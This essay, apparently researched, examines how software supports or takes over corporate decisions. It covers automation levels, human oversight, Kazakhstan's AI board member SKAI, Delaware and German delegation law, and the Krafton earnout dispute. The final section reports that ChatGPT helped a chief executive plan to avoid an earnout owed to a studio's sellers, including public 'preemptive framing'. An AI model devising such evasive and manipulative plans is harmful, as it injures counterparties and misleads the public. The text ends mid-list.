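# Decision support and automated decision-making in company management: where one ends and the other begins

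## What a business decision is, and how software can take part in it

A company's software can add up last week's sales, forecast next week's, recommend a price, rank job applicants, or send an order to a supplier before anyone has looked at it. Using software to inform, rank or recommend while a person makes the choice is usually called decision support. If the software's output settles the choice without a real contribution from a person, the process is called automated decision-making. The two carry different legal and ethical duties, so companies, regulators and courts need some way to tell them apart. This is hard because the same program can support a decision in one office and settle it in another. The distinction depends largely on what the people around the program do, and on what a company's decision consists of.

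### Who decides in a company

A company acts only through people, and company law determines who they are. Shareholders (American law usually calls them stockholders) provide the money. They elect the directors and can usually remove them, as the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer explains, but they don't run the business. The practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) explains that in Delaware, a leading state for incorporation, the stockholders' investment is at risk and the directors manage it. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a company's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, some major transactions need the stockholders' consent as well as the board's approval.

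The words "under the direction of" allow a board to leave decisions to others. A board that meets several times a year can't choose a supplier of lawn sprinklers, so it appoints officers, such as a chief executive and a head of finance, who hand parts of their job to managers and employees further down. Delegation means giving a task or a power to someone else while keeping responsibility for it. The State of New Hampshire's *New Hampshire Business Corporation Act* explicitly lets people exercise corporate powers "by or under the authority of" the board. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a teaching text on the Delaware statute, notes that a board may also give almost all of its authority to committees of its own members. How much of that authority directors may give to a machine is a separate question, which depends on their legal duties.

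At a chain of garden stores, for example, the board approves a budget for the year, the chief executive divides it among departments, the head of buying divides her share among product lines, and a buyer gets permission to sign orders of up to $50,000. When that buyer orders sprinklers, she uses a small part of the authority delegated by the board. Software that takes over some of her work uses part of that same authority, and someone above her had to allow it.

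### Stages and levels of automation

Making a decision involves gathering information, working out what it means, choosing a course of action and carrying it out. Software can do any of these, wholly or in part. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) develops this idea into a framework that automation researchers still use. It calls the four stages information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation.

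Behind their model stands an older scale with a less corporate origin. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, where an operator and a computer share the work of steering the craft and moving its mechanical arms. They needed a way to describe how much of the work the computer did. In the version of 2000 the scale has ten levels, which run roughly as follows:

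1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts alone.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it.
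10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

These levels mostly describe choosing and acting. Parasuraman and colleagues added a separate grade, from low to high, for each of the four stages. The garden chain may automatically record every sale and forecast demand, leave the choice of quantity entirely to the buyer, and then automatically send her order to the supplier. A single overall grade would describe this decision poorly, because it is highly automated at three stages and manual at one.

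A company can therefore say truthfully that a person chooses, although software has already selected what that person sees. A buyer looking at a list of products "at risk of selling out" won't think about the products missing from it. Parasuraman and colleagues had something like this in mind when they wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They proposed judging any planned automation first by its effects on the person (workload, awareness of the situation, complacency, loss of skill), and then by the reliability of the machine and the consequences of a wrong action. Loss of skill is easy to overlook in an office. A buyer who hasn't forecast sprinkler sales for two years may no longer recognize a bad forecast.

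*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) identifies a defect in the scale, however, at the step from level 5 to level 6. Baum and Laux argue that this step, presented as one more increment, changes the person's role in kind as well as in degree. At level 5 nothing happens without the person, whereas at level 6 the action goes ahead without them. They call the first arrangement a gate and the second a switch. An ordinary stock order shows the difference.

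### One stock order in four settings

Suppose the garden chain sells 300 sprinklers a week and its supplier needs two weeks to deliver. The chain wants 200 spare units on hand in case sales run high, so it should reorder when stock falls below 300 × 2 + 200 = 800 units. Stock has just fallen to 790. A normal order covers four weeks of sales, or 1,200 units, and costs $24,000 at $20 each. But the buyer heard on the radio that the city will soon ban lawn watering because of a drought. The software works from past sales, which don't reflect the ban.

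In the simplest setting, the software shows her sales and stock figures, and she makes the forecast, chooses the quantity and places any order. Because she makes the decision, she can take the news about the drought into account, and she orders nothing. This setting is level 1 for the choice itself, however sophisticated the charts are.

If the software proposes an order of 1,200 sprinklers that the buyer must approve, its proposal is a recommendation, which names one action and takes effect only if someone accepts it. This arrangement is at level 5. If the buyer is ill, the order isn't placed. If she rejects the proposal because of the drought, her rejection is an override. She contributes permission and any knowledge the software lacks.

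How much that amounts to depends on how much time she has for each proposal. If the chain's software produces 400 proposals a day and she gives each one thirty seconds, she needs three hours and twenty minutes. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* describes reviewers who have seconds for each case and become a routine step in a process that has in effect already reached its result. Daria Hvizdalova of Make, an automation company, told ITPro that a person who approves 99% of proposals is probably a rubber stamp. A high approval rate is a useful warning sign but not proof, since most stock proposals may be right. Whether she catches the bad proposals is better evidence, because a buyer who approves 396 of 400 and rejects the four that are wrong is doing her job, even though her approval rate is 99%.

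In the third setting, which is level 6, the software will send the order at nine tomorrow unless the buyer objects. If she is ill, 1,200 sprinklers now arrive anyway. On most days she doesn't change any orders. Her silence may mean that she checked the order and agreed, or that she was on vacation, and the purchase record looks the same either way. Baum and Laux don't dismiss silence from a person who is watching, because she would have stopped a bad order. When she does object, her part in that order is decisive, because the software would otherwise have sent it.

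Finally, the software orders by itself and sends the buyer a monthly report, which is closest to level 7. By the time she reads it, the sprinklers may be in the warehouse. She can tell the software to stop buying them or change the rule for how many to buy, but this affects only future orders. On Baum and Laux's account, the test is whether she can step in before the output takes effect. If the software held a month's orders until she had reviewed them, she could still stop each one, despite the delay.

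She could also have set a cap when the chain installed the software, so that any order above $10,000 would wait for a person. The $24,000 sprinkler order would then wait for her, putting her back at level 5, while orders for watering cans and gloves would still go out without her seeing them. Her role would therefore depend on the size of the order. The ITPro article gives a similar example with invoices. An AI agent (an AI system that uses tools, such as payment or messaging, to carry out several steps toward a goal) might settle small discrepancies itself, refer unusual ones to a person, and have no power over a supplier's bank details. Labeling the whole workflow "autonomous" or "human approved" would hide these differences.

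### In, on and over the loop

People who write about automation usually describe these arrangements in terms of a loop. A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect, as the buyer does in the second setting. A human on the loop monitors software that acts by itself, and may intervene, as in the third. The fourth is a weaker version of this, because the buyer intervenes too late to affect the order in question. Some writers use "human over the loop" as another name for "on the loop", while others use it for a person who sets the limits within which the software runs. Baum and Laux treat setting limits as a form of being on the loop, which they call anticipatory.

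Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the image of a loop. They point out that it comes from control engineering, where signals travel from sensors to a controller and commands travel back to the machine. An order for sprinklers has no such return path. The phrase is also confusing because, in everyday speech, keeping someone "in the loop" only means keeping them informed. A company can then advertise a human in the loop when that person only receives copies of decisions, and customers will assume the person makes them. The paper's term for this practice is "humanwashing", modeled on "greenwashing".

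Baum and Laux agree that the spatial image obscures more than it reveals. They keep the terms but define them causally: a person is in the loop if the process can produce no decision without that person's contribution. This definition separates the second setting from the third, which the loose usage does not. It doesn't distinguish a buyer who reads a proposal from one who clicks through it, because it counts a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine". They accept this limit, arguing that a person can occupy the right position without having the capacity, information and authority to use it. The fuller condition is usually called meaningful human involvement, which means review by a person with the information, competence, time and authority to change the result. Several statutes contain some version of it.

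Baum and Laux also distinguish between people who form their judgment beside a system and people who form it through the system. If the buyer writes down her own estimate of 100 before she sees the figure of 1,200, there are two separate opinions to compare. If she starts from 1,200 and asks whether it looks reasonable, her opinion is only partly separate from the system's. Her position in the process is the same in both cases, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, can affect her judgment more in the second.

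### Three questions to ask of any decision

The sprinkler order raises three questions: who had the authority to decide, whose output determined the result, and who could in practice have changed it. In a small shop where the owner counts the stock and phones the supplier, the answer to all three is the owner, but the answers can differ once software takes part.

| Setting | Who had the authority | Whose output set the quantity | Who could have changed this order |
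|---|---|---|---|
| Software shows sales data | The buyer, within her spending limit | The buyer | The buyer |
| Software proposes, buyer approves | The buyer | The software, if she accepts the figure | The buyer, if she has time to examine it |
| Software orders unless the buyer objects within a day | The head of buying, who set up the arrangement; the buyer holds a veto | The software, unless she objects | The buyer, for one day |
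| Software orders and reports monthly | The head of buying | The software | Nobody who relies on the monthly report |

Authority is set by rules and documents, such as job descriptions, spending limits and board resolutions. The test of influence is what would have happened if the software had proposed 600 sprinklers and everything else had stayed the same. If 600 would have arrived, the software's output determined the result, whoever signed the form. The test of practical power is whether the order would have changed in time if the software's output had stayed the same but the person had a good reason to disagree. The buyer with 400 proposals on her desk has all the authority she needs but very little influence, and on a busy morning she has little practical power either.

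This gap is older than AI. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs whose holders had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The opposite mismatch also occurs. A technician in the garden chain's computer department could have stopped the sprinkler order at any moment by halting the ordering program, but he had no authority over stock, so it would be odd to call the order his decision. A company therefore can't show that a person made a decision merely by pointing to someone who could have stopped the program.

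### Decisions about the business and decisions about people

Setting prices, buying stock, entering a new market and buying another firm are decisions about the business. If software orders too many sprinklers for a chain, the loss falls on the company that chose to use it. Company law governs how directors and officers take such decisions, and competition law limits what companies may do about prices. Lending, hiring and dismissal are decisions about people. A wrong output can deprive someone of a loan or a job, and that person usually had no say in whether the company used software. Data protection, employment and anti-discrimination law apply to these decisions, and some of the rules depend directly on the part a human played. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, has special rules for decisions about individuals "based solely on automated processing".

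So the same arrangement can be lawful for sprinklers and unlawful for loans. The division isn't always clear. Rent is a price, but it can affect whether a tenant keeps their home. And a sales forecast used to set next month's stock can also be used to set staffing, which may reduce a particular cashier's hours.

### How far companies have gone

Surveys give a rough idea of how widely companies now use such software. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. Among respondents from companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling AI agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. Half of all respondents said AI helped them make better decisions.

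A company that is "scaling agents" may still require approval for everything its agents do, so these figures don't measure how much agents decide. The agents also aren't mostly in management. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press summary of the same survey, lists information technology first, at 12% of respondents, followed by knowledge management at 11% and software engineering at 10%, with manufacturing last at 3%.

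More dramatic figures come from a survey of British executives by Confluent, a company that sells data software and so has an interest in the answer. Associations Now's *Can AI Make Executive Decisions?* reports that 62% said they use AI to make most of their decisions and 46% said they now rely on AI more than on their colleagues' advice, but it gives no sample size. Even if these answers are accurate, "use AI to make" could describe an executive who asks a chatbot to summarize a report, which is decision support, or one who does whatever the chatbot recommends and so may contribute little to the decision.

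According to a 1979 IBM training manual, a computer "must never make a management decision" because it "can never be held accountable" (quoted in Bonderud, 2025, *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website). This much-repeated rule permits the first two sprinkler settings and forbids the last two. It also permits the buyer to approve 400 proposals without reading them, which seems to defeat its purpose.

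Hardly anyone disputes the premise, because a company can't discipline or sue a program. But the conclusion also requires that whoever makes a decision be the one who answers for it. Delegation already separates the two roles, since the head of buying answers for orders that her buyers place. Donna Wilczek of Basware, an invoicing software company, draws the natural inference in the ITPro article: "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." On this view, a company may let software place orders as long as a particular person answers for the arrangement.

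Delegating to a program still differs from delegating to a buyer. The buyer can explain her decision and can lose her job over it, so both she and her manager answer for a bad order. When a program places the order, only the manager can answer for it, and several managers may each have approved part of the program. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, warns that shared accountability often leads to none. One named manager is probably enough for an order of sprinklers, which can be returned to the supplier. It is much less clear that one is enough for closing a factory, which is harder to undo.

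## An AI board member in Kazakhstan, and what company law lets directors hand over

In September 2025 the government of Kazakhstan gave a piece of software called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) a seat on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund that owns some of the country's largest oil, mining, railway and energy companies. Boards of directors usually keep the largest decisions for themselves, such as closing a factory or buying a competitor. Most companies that let software shape a decision still have a person sign it, but Kazakhstan tried to give the software the authority to decide, and this soon conflicted with company law.

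### SKAI's seat and its votes

The government is Samruk-Kazyna's only shareholder and elects its directors. One director left the board on September 25, and SKAI joined the next day, according to *Board of Directors and its Committees*, a chapter of the fund's report for 2025. A week later the fund presented SKAI to Kazakhstan's president at a technology forum. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI as a "digital independent member" of the board with voting rights. Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, spoke of a "quantum leap" in which technology and people were starting to make decisions together.

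SKAI uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model (a program that learns to produce text from large amounts of existing text). It runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, a telecommunications company in the fund's portfolio. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025) reports that the fund uploaded all its board documents from 2008 onward so that SKAI could produce recommendations and decisions on each agenda item.

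At SKAI's first meeting, the board reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of 2025. The prime minister's office says SKAI reported that purchases from Kazakh producers had risen by 75%, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge. The office says SKAI also reported 7,227 contracts with 497 producers, compared with 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier. The earlier figures look wrong because they show fewer contracts than producers. The press office may have introduced the error, but a director might ask about it.

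A finance department could have supplied the same figures without being called a director, but SKAI also voted. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports Zhakupov's statement that SKAI "voted on all the items" at that meeting. The fund's managing director for digitalization gave more detail in January 2026, in BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына* (2026). Each meeting has three to seven items, and SKAI produces an opinion on each and votes accordingly. He said it had voted in favor of practically all of them, like the other members. He counted six meetings, which matches the fund's report, where SKAI's attendance is listed as six out of seven. A note to the table attributes members' absences to "objective reasons", so it's unclear why SKAI missed the seventh.

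The board decides by simple majority, and in the autumn of 2025 it consisted of six people and SKAI. If all seven voted, a motion needed four votes to pass, so SKAI's vote could decide the result only if the people split three to three. SKAI's written opinions may have persuaded someone before a vote, but the published accounts give no example.

Vyacheslav Polovinko, a media analyst, told Fergana News when the fund announced the appointment that SKAI has one vote among several and that people write its prompts, the instructions that tell it what to do. He expected the prompts to stay secret. Whoever writes them has some control over SKAI's vote without having been elected to the board.

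### The regulator's objection

Under Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, only a natural person (a human being) may be a director. QAMS, an association of minority shareholders, asked the country's financial regulator whether SKAI's appointment complied with the law, and published the reply, which TASS quotes in *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*. The regulator said the rule is mandatory for every joint-stock company, whoever owns it and whether or not the state holds shares. It added that an independent director must have professional judgment, bear personal responsibility and be free of conflicts of interest.

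The fund had relied on its own special law, under which its board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, an analysis for the law firm Unicase, finds this unconvincing. The provision covers who elects the directors but not who qualifies, and general company law applies wherever the special law has no different rule. Ospanov seems to be right, because if the power to elect directors included the power to ignore their required qualifications, the government could presumably make anything a director.

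Ospanov also points out that a program can't sign a ballot, yet a director in Kazakhstan may not delegate the job. In 2025, 16 of the fund's 21 board meetings took place by absentee ballot. Someone has to upload the papers, set up SKAI's participation and sign the form. A court might treat that person as doing the director's work, which the law forbids, or might disregard the ballot and ask whether the board still had a quorum. The board decides on bond issues and on buying or selling stakes of 10% or more in other companies, and Ospanov advises investors to get written promises of compensation in case a court cancels such a decision.

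Few people could bring that case, though. The law gives the right to shareholders and to directors who missed the meeting or voted against the decision, and the only shareholder is the government, which appointed SKAI.

SKAI has kept its seat. The Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) appears to count it as a director, although its notices don't name SKAI. KASE's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025) reported six members after the September departure. Its *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors of Sovereign Welfare Fund* (2025) reported eight in December, when only one more person had joined. An announcement by Samruk-Kazyna (2025) that same week also counted eight members and called four of them independent. Four of the people hold that title, so the fund had apparently stopped counting SKAI as independent before the regulator's reply became public.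 *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a chapter in a draft listing document filed in Hong Kong in 2026 for Kazakhstan's state railway, describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis". The *Board of Directors* page on the fund's website lists it simply as a member.

### A seat without a vote

Other companies have avoided the legal problem by not giving the software a vote. International Holding Company, an investment group in Abu Dhabi, created the post of AI observer for Aiden Insight, a system made by the technology company G42. According to Ospanov, Aiden Insight follows the board's discussion as it happens, picks out the main themes and offers analysis and recommendations. Fergana News confirms that it doesn't vote. An observer doesn't sign ballots or count toward a quorum, so nobody can challenge the board's decisions on the ground that it was present.

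The observer could still influence the board more than SKAI does. If the directors agreed never to buy a company unless the observer recommended it, the observer would have a veto over acquisitions, whereas SKAI's formal vote matters only when the other directors split three to three. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is usually the chair's job. If one of six deadlocked directors changes sides on a deal because the software recommended it, the software has decided the outcome, but the minutes will show only four human votes for and two against.

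### Who may be a director

Company law in Delaware and Germany would also keep SKAI off the board. Section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation statute requires every director to be a natural person. In Germany, section 76(3) of the Stock Corporation Act (the *Aktiengesetz*) allows only a natural person with full legal capacity to join the management board, which runs the company. Section 100 applies the same condition to the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the managers.

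British law is looser. Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person, so companies can hold the other seats. Software has no legal personality and can't be a director in its own name, but a company could hold a seat and have its staff vote according to a program's output. Parliament voted in 2015 to ban most corporate directors but let the government choose when the ban would start, and for years no government set a date.

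The usual reason for requiring directors to be people is that nobody can hold a computer accountable, as IBM's old training manual put it. The natural-person rule ensures that there is someone a court can disqualify or order to pay damages, but it does not govern where that person's opinion comes from. Five people who always follow the same model's recommendations when they vote are a valid Delaware board under section 141(b). Whether they are doing their job depends on the law of delegation, reliance and care.

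### What a board may delegate

Under Delaware's section 141(a), boards may delegate nearly all of a company's business but may not abdicate their duty to govern it. The Delaware Supreme Court explained the difference in *Grimes v. Donald* (1996). DSC Communications, a maker of telephone equipment, had promised its chief executive, James Donald, responsibility for the company's general management. His contract also let him leave with a large payment if he believed in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably in his work. A stockholder named Grimes argued that the directors had abdicated because the prospect of this payment would keep them from overruling Donald.

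He lost on this point. The contract might make some choices expensive, but it left the board legally free to make them. The court held that an informed decision to delegate is "as much an exercise of business judgment as any other". It contrasted Donald's contract with the 1950s agreement in *Abercrombie v. Davies*, which required directors to vote however the stockholders' agents decided, or however an arbitrator decided if the agents couldn't agree. A Delaware judge had struck that agreement down because it took away the directors' own judgment.

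These cases can be applied to software fairly easily. A board that lets a program order stock, reads reports on the results and can switch the program off has delegated a task. If a board signed a ten-year contract to accept a model's decision on every acquisition, the model would be in the position of the arbitrator in *Abercrombie*, and the contract would probably fail. The hard case is a board that can still vote no but has little basis for doing so, for example because the company has dismissed the analysts who could value a target without the model. Its directors would have little trouble under *Grimes*, since their formal powers are intact.

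Founders of a Delaware company can't use its certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, to give the board's powers to software. Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets the certificate give those powers only to a "person or persons". German law has a similar effect. Section 76(1) of the Stock Corporation Act requires the management board to run the company on its own responsibility, and German lawyers generally conclude that the board may delegate the preparation and execution of leadership decisions, but not the decisions themselves.

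In a Board Intelligence survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions should stay with people. Board Intelligence sells AI software to boards, and the figure doesn't show how many boards have reached a decision. The firm's chief executive, Pippa Begg, told Birchall that AI might one day interrupt a meeting to disagree with the directors, but that giving it a formal vote would be "a dangerous leap".

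### Relying on a model

Directors can't investigate everything themselves, so the law lets them base decisions on information or advice from others, which is called reliance. Section 141(e) of the Delaware statute fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports and opinions from its officers, employees and board committees. It extends the same protection to advice from "any other person" if the company selected that person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the person's professional or expert competence.

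The section was plainly written with bankers, lawyers and accountants in mind. A model isn't a person and has no professional standing to check, so it doesn't fit the part about outside experts. A company might instead argue that the model's output is one of the company's records, though this is a stretch if the output is a prediction about another company that it doesn't yet own. More plausibly, the chief financial officer could run the model and present the result as her own report. The directors would then be relying on her, and her competence would include choosing and checking her tools. Lawyers would presumably treat her use of a spreadsheet the same way.

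The second route works well as long as she understands what she is presenting. If she can't explain why the model produced its output, she adds no expertise to it. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that section 141(e) covers "good faith, not blind, reliance". In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), it listed ways a plaintiff can overcome that protection, for example by showing that the directors chose the expert carelessly, had no reasonable grounds to think the expert competent, or missed something obvious. Directors who bought a model after one sales presentation would be vulnerable on the first two grounds.

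Section 141(e) also protects directors only. It doesn't mention officers, such as the chief executive in *Fortis v. Krafton* who followed a chatbot's plan.

### Care and oversight

Reliance helps directors qualify for the broader protection of the business judgment rule. Under this rule, courts don't second-guess decisions that directors made on an informed basis, in good faith and without a personal interest. Directors who meet these conditions are protected even if a merger they approved loses half its value. The rule applies only if the directors actually made a decision.

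*Van Gorkom* is the best-known case of a board that failed in its duty to inform itself. The directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railcars, approved its sale at $55 a share after a two-hour meeting. They had listened to a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, and hadn't read the merger agreement. Nobody told them how he had arrived at $55, and they didn't ask. The price was well above the market price and may have been a good one, but the court still found the directors grossly negligent because they hadn't found out what the company was worth.

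If a model had taken Van Gorkom's place, the directors would still have had a number and a recommendation, with no account of how one led to the other. But a board today would risk less money, because in 1986 Delaware allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies did so. A court may still stop a deal or criticize the directors in public.

The exemption doesn't cover bad faith, so directors can still be liable for breaching their duty of oversight. Under *In re Caremark* (1996) and later cases, directors act in bad faith if they make no attempt to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, or if they set one up and consciously ignore it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak.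 The complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no regular reports on it.

For a company that lets software make many of its decisions, the equivalent would be a board that never hears what the software is doing. However, the courts apply this duty mainly to violations of law and have been reluctant to extend it to ordinary business risk. It therefore fits software that illegally rejects loan applicants better than software that overpays for sprinklers.

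### An acquisition nobody can explain

Katja Langenbucher, a law professor in Frankfurt, argues that directors must own their decisions. They may use AI to inform a judgment, but the judgment must remain theirs, and they must be able to stand behind it. This requires more than having a person cast the vote, but it isn't obvious how much a director must understand before a decision counts as hers.

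Suppose a manufacturer can buy a smaller rival for $400 million. Its finance department, using ordinary methods, values the rival at $380 million. A model trained on thousands of past takeovers values it at $520 million and recommends buying. Nobody at the company, including the people who run the model, can explain the $140 million difference.

The model's estimate may reflect what buyers in similar deals did next, which was to close the rival's factory and move production to their own. The directors might or might not be willing to do that, but if they vote for the purchase without knowing, they commit themselves to a plan they never discussed. Or the model may have learned mostly from years when borrowing was cheap, in which case the extra $140 million depends on interest rates that no longer apply. The directors would want to act differently in these two cases, but the estimate is $520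 million in both. I think the best reason for requiring ownership is that the directors can't tell from the number what they are agreeing to.

Directors probably do not need to understand the model's inner workings. They accept a geologist's estimate of an ore deposit without being able to repeat her analysis, partly because geologists have a track record. If the model had often been right where the finance department was wrong, directors would have a reason to give weight to its output, and they could take responsibility for a decision based on that reason.

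But acquisitions rarely produce such a record. A company that follows the model on three deals a year has 30 results after a decade. If 21 of them turned out well, the success rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The true rate could be 54%, which may be no better than the finance department's. Stock-ordering software that makes 400 proposals a day produces more evidence in a morning. A board can therefore reasonably trust software that doesn't explain its proposals for sprinklers, but still demand reasons before it buys a company.

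Mark Freebairn, who heads the board practice at the search firm Odgers, asked Birchall, "How can you test what an algorithm tells you is right?" Asking the model for its reasons may not help much, since a language model can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. According to the head of Diligent, which makes software for boards, a director at one company that makes many acquisitions asks an AI for arguments against every deal. This use largely avoids the problem, because the directors can check each objection themselves and a bad one takes up only a few minutes.

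If the purchase failed, a Delaware court would probably still protect the manufacturer's directors, provided they had questioned the estimate, compared it with the finance department's and recorded why they chose one over the other. Directors who adopted the $520 million estimate without these checks would be more like Trans Union's directors, though they would probably pay no damages. Langenbucher's standard therefore requires more of directors than courts are likely to enforce through damages.

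### Companies that would run themselves

Some legal scholars expect the requirement that directors be human to look outdated eventually. In *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller accept that AI now mostly assists people, but argue that it may later replace them, even at the top of a company. They expect this to begin with "self-driving subsidiaries", which perform very limited functions inside a larger group. A plausible example would be a subsidiary that owns one building and collects the rent. Andon Market, a shop managed by an AI agent, is a small experiment in the same direction.

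Armour and Eidenmüller don't think such companies would need less law. Much of company law exists because managers may be lazy or serve themselves at the shareholders' expense. If software replaced the managers, they argue, the main concern would become "algorithmic failure", in which a program breaks the law and seriously harms people outside the company. Someone would also have to state the company's goals explicitly, since a program instructed only to maximize profit might treat a fine as one more cost. Limited liability makes the problem worse, because a parent company normally loses no more than it invested in a subsidiary and so has less reason to worry about harm the subsidiary's software does to outsiders.

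Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, described a way to put a program in control of a company without new legislation in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). A person sets up a limited liability company, a flexible American form that needs no board, and adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a program determines. The founder then withdraws, leaving a company with no members that still follows the program. This also removes the person whom others in this debate want to hold responsible. One obstacle is that many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days.

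A more modest claim is that directors may come to have a duty to use AI. An American shipping case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), suggests how this could happen. An appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio receivers and so missed the weather warnings. Most owners hadn't fitted radios either, but the court decided that a whole trade could be too slow to adopt a useful device. British company law could develop in the same way, because section 174 of the Companies Act measures a director against the care and skill reasonably expected of someone in her position. Once most boards use a model to assess proposed takeovers, a board that doesn't may have to explain why. Such a duty is less likely to have much force in Delaware, where the threshold is gross negligence.

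A duty to consult AI wouldn't oblige directors to follow its advice, but in practice the difference might be small. Directors who rejected the model's recommendation and lost money would have created the best evidence against themselves, whereas those who followed it could cite it in their defense if they lost money. Cautious boards would therefore learn to agree with the model, using less of their legal authority each year even though they kept all of it.

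Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche reply to the enthusiasts in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (2020). The fallacy is to compare flawed human directors with an imaginary perfect machine. In practice, people with their own interests select the software, choose its data and set its goals. Managers who control it can use it to serve themselves, so their conflict with shareholders continues in a form that outsiders find harder to see.

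SKAI fits this description closely. The fund hoped SKAI would bring more transparency and independent analysis to the board, whose job includes supervising the fund's management. But the fund supplied SKAI's documents, one of the fund's companies operates the supercomputer, and according to BAQ.KZ a government ministry owns the language model. A human director who suspected that management was leaving something out could ask for other papers, call an outside expert or resign in protest, but SKAI has only the material the fund gives it.

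## A chief executive who followed a chatbot's plan

In June 2025 Changhan Kim, chief executive of the South Korean video game company Krafton, consulted ChatGPT about a payment he didn't want to make, and the company then carried out most of the plan ChatGPT produced. ChatGPT had no position at Krafton, whereas SKAI has a vote on a board but may never have changed a result with it. The dispute that followed reached the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company cases. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) reconstructed the episode from internal messages and testimony. Her account gives enough detail to consider how much of the decision was Kim's and how much came from the chatbot.

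### A payment that grew with every sale

In October 2021 Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio that makes the underwater game *Subnautica*. It paid $500 million upfront and promised an earnout, a later payment of up to $250 million depending on the studio's revenue. Krafton would owe nothing until revenue passed $69.8 million, then $3.12 for every further dollar, reaching the full $250 million at about $150 million in revenue. The earnout counted revenue from the studio's best four consecutive quarters before the end of 2025, a deadline the sellers could extend by six months.

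This formula gave Krafton a reason to want its subsidiary to sell less, or later. Between the threshold and the cap, each extra dollar of revenue cost Krafton $3.12, while a game released after the period ended would add nothing to what it owed. The sellers protected themselves by keeping "operational control" of the studio. Its founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its chief executive, Ted Gill, would decide on products, budgets, staff and launches as long as at least one of them worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for "Cause", which the contract limited to serious misconduct such as fraud.

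The earnout didn't depend on their staying. If one of them resigned, the revenue that counted toward it fell by only $1 million, so resignations would barely change what Krafton owed. A late launch could change the amount a great deal.

### From a forecast to three dismissals

The studio planned to release *Subnautica 2* in August 2025 in "early access", which means selling an unfinished game and improving it with players' feedback. In May, Krafton's finance staff forecast that the release would trigger an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. Krafton's analysis valued the studio at about $93.5 million. Kim had led the acquisition and feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover".

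On May 20 he asked Cleveland whether there was any need to rush the release. A week later some Krafton executives said the game wasn't ready, though the company's creative director thought it was better to release it that year. Thiago Oliveira, whom Krafton had assigned to support the studio, told a colleague he was starting to think people were looking for excuses not to pay.

Kim began to consider dismissals. On June 2 Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him that even a dismissal for cause would probably leave the earnout payable, and could bring a lawsuit and harm the company's reputation. (*How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, by the Mayer Brown lawyers Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, attributes this warning to Krafton's legal team, but it came in a message from her.) Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which answered that the earnout would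 be difficult to cancel. He complained to Maria Park that Krafton had "a contract under which we can only be dragged around", and that the studio could set the release date without Krafton.

He kept consulting it anyway. At ChatGPT's suggestion he formed a task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. ChatGPT also produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", which Kim sent to Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations. Its main recommendations were to:

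- repeat in public that quality and fans' trust came first, which it called "preemptive framing";
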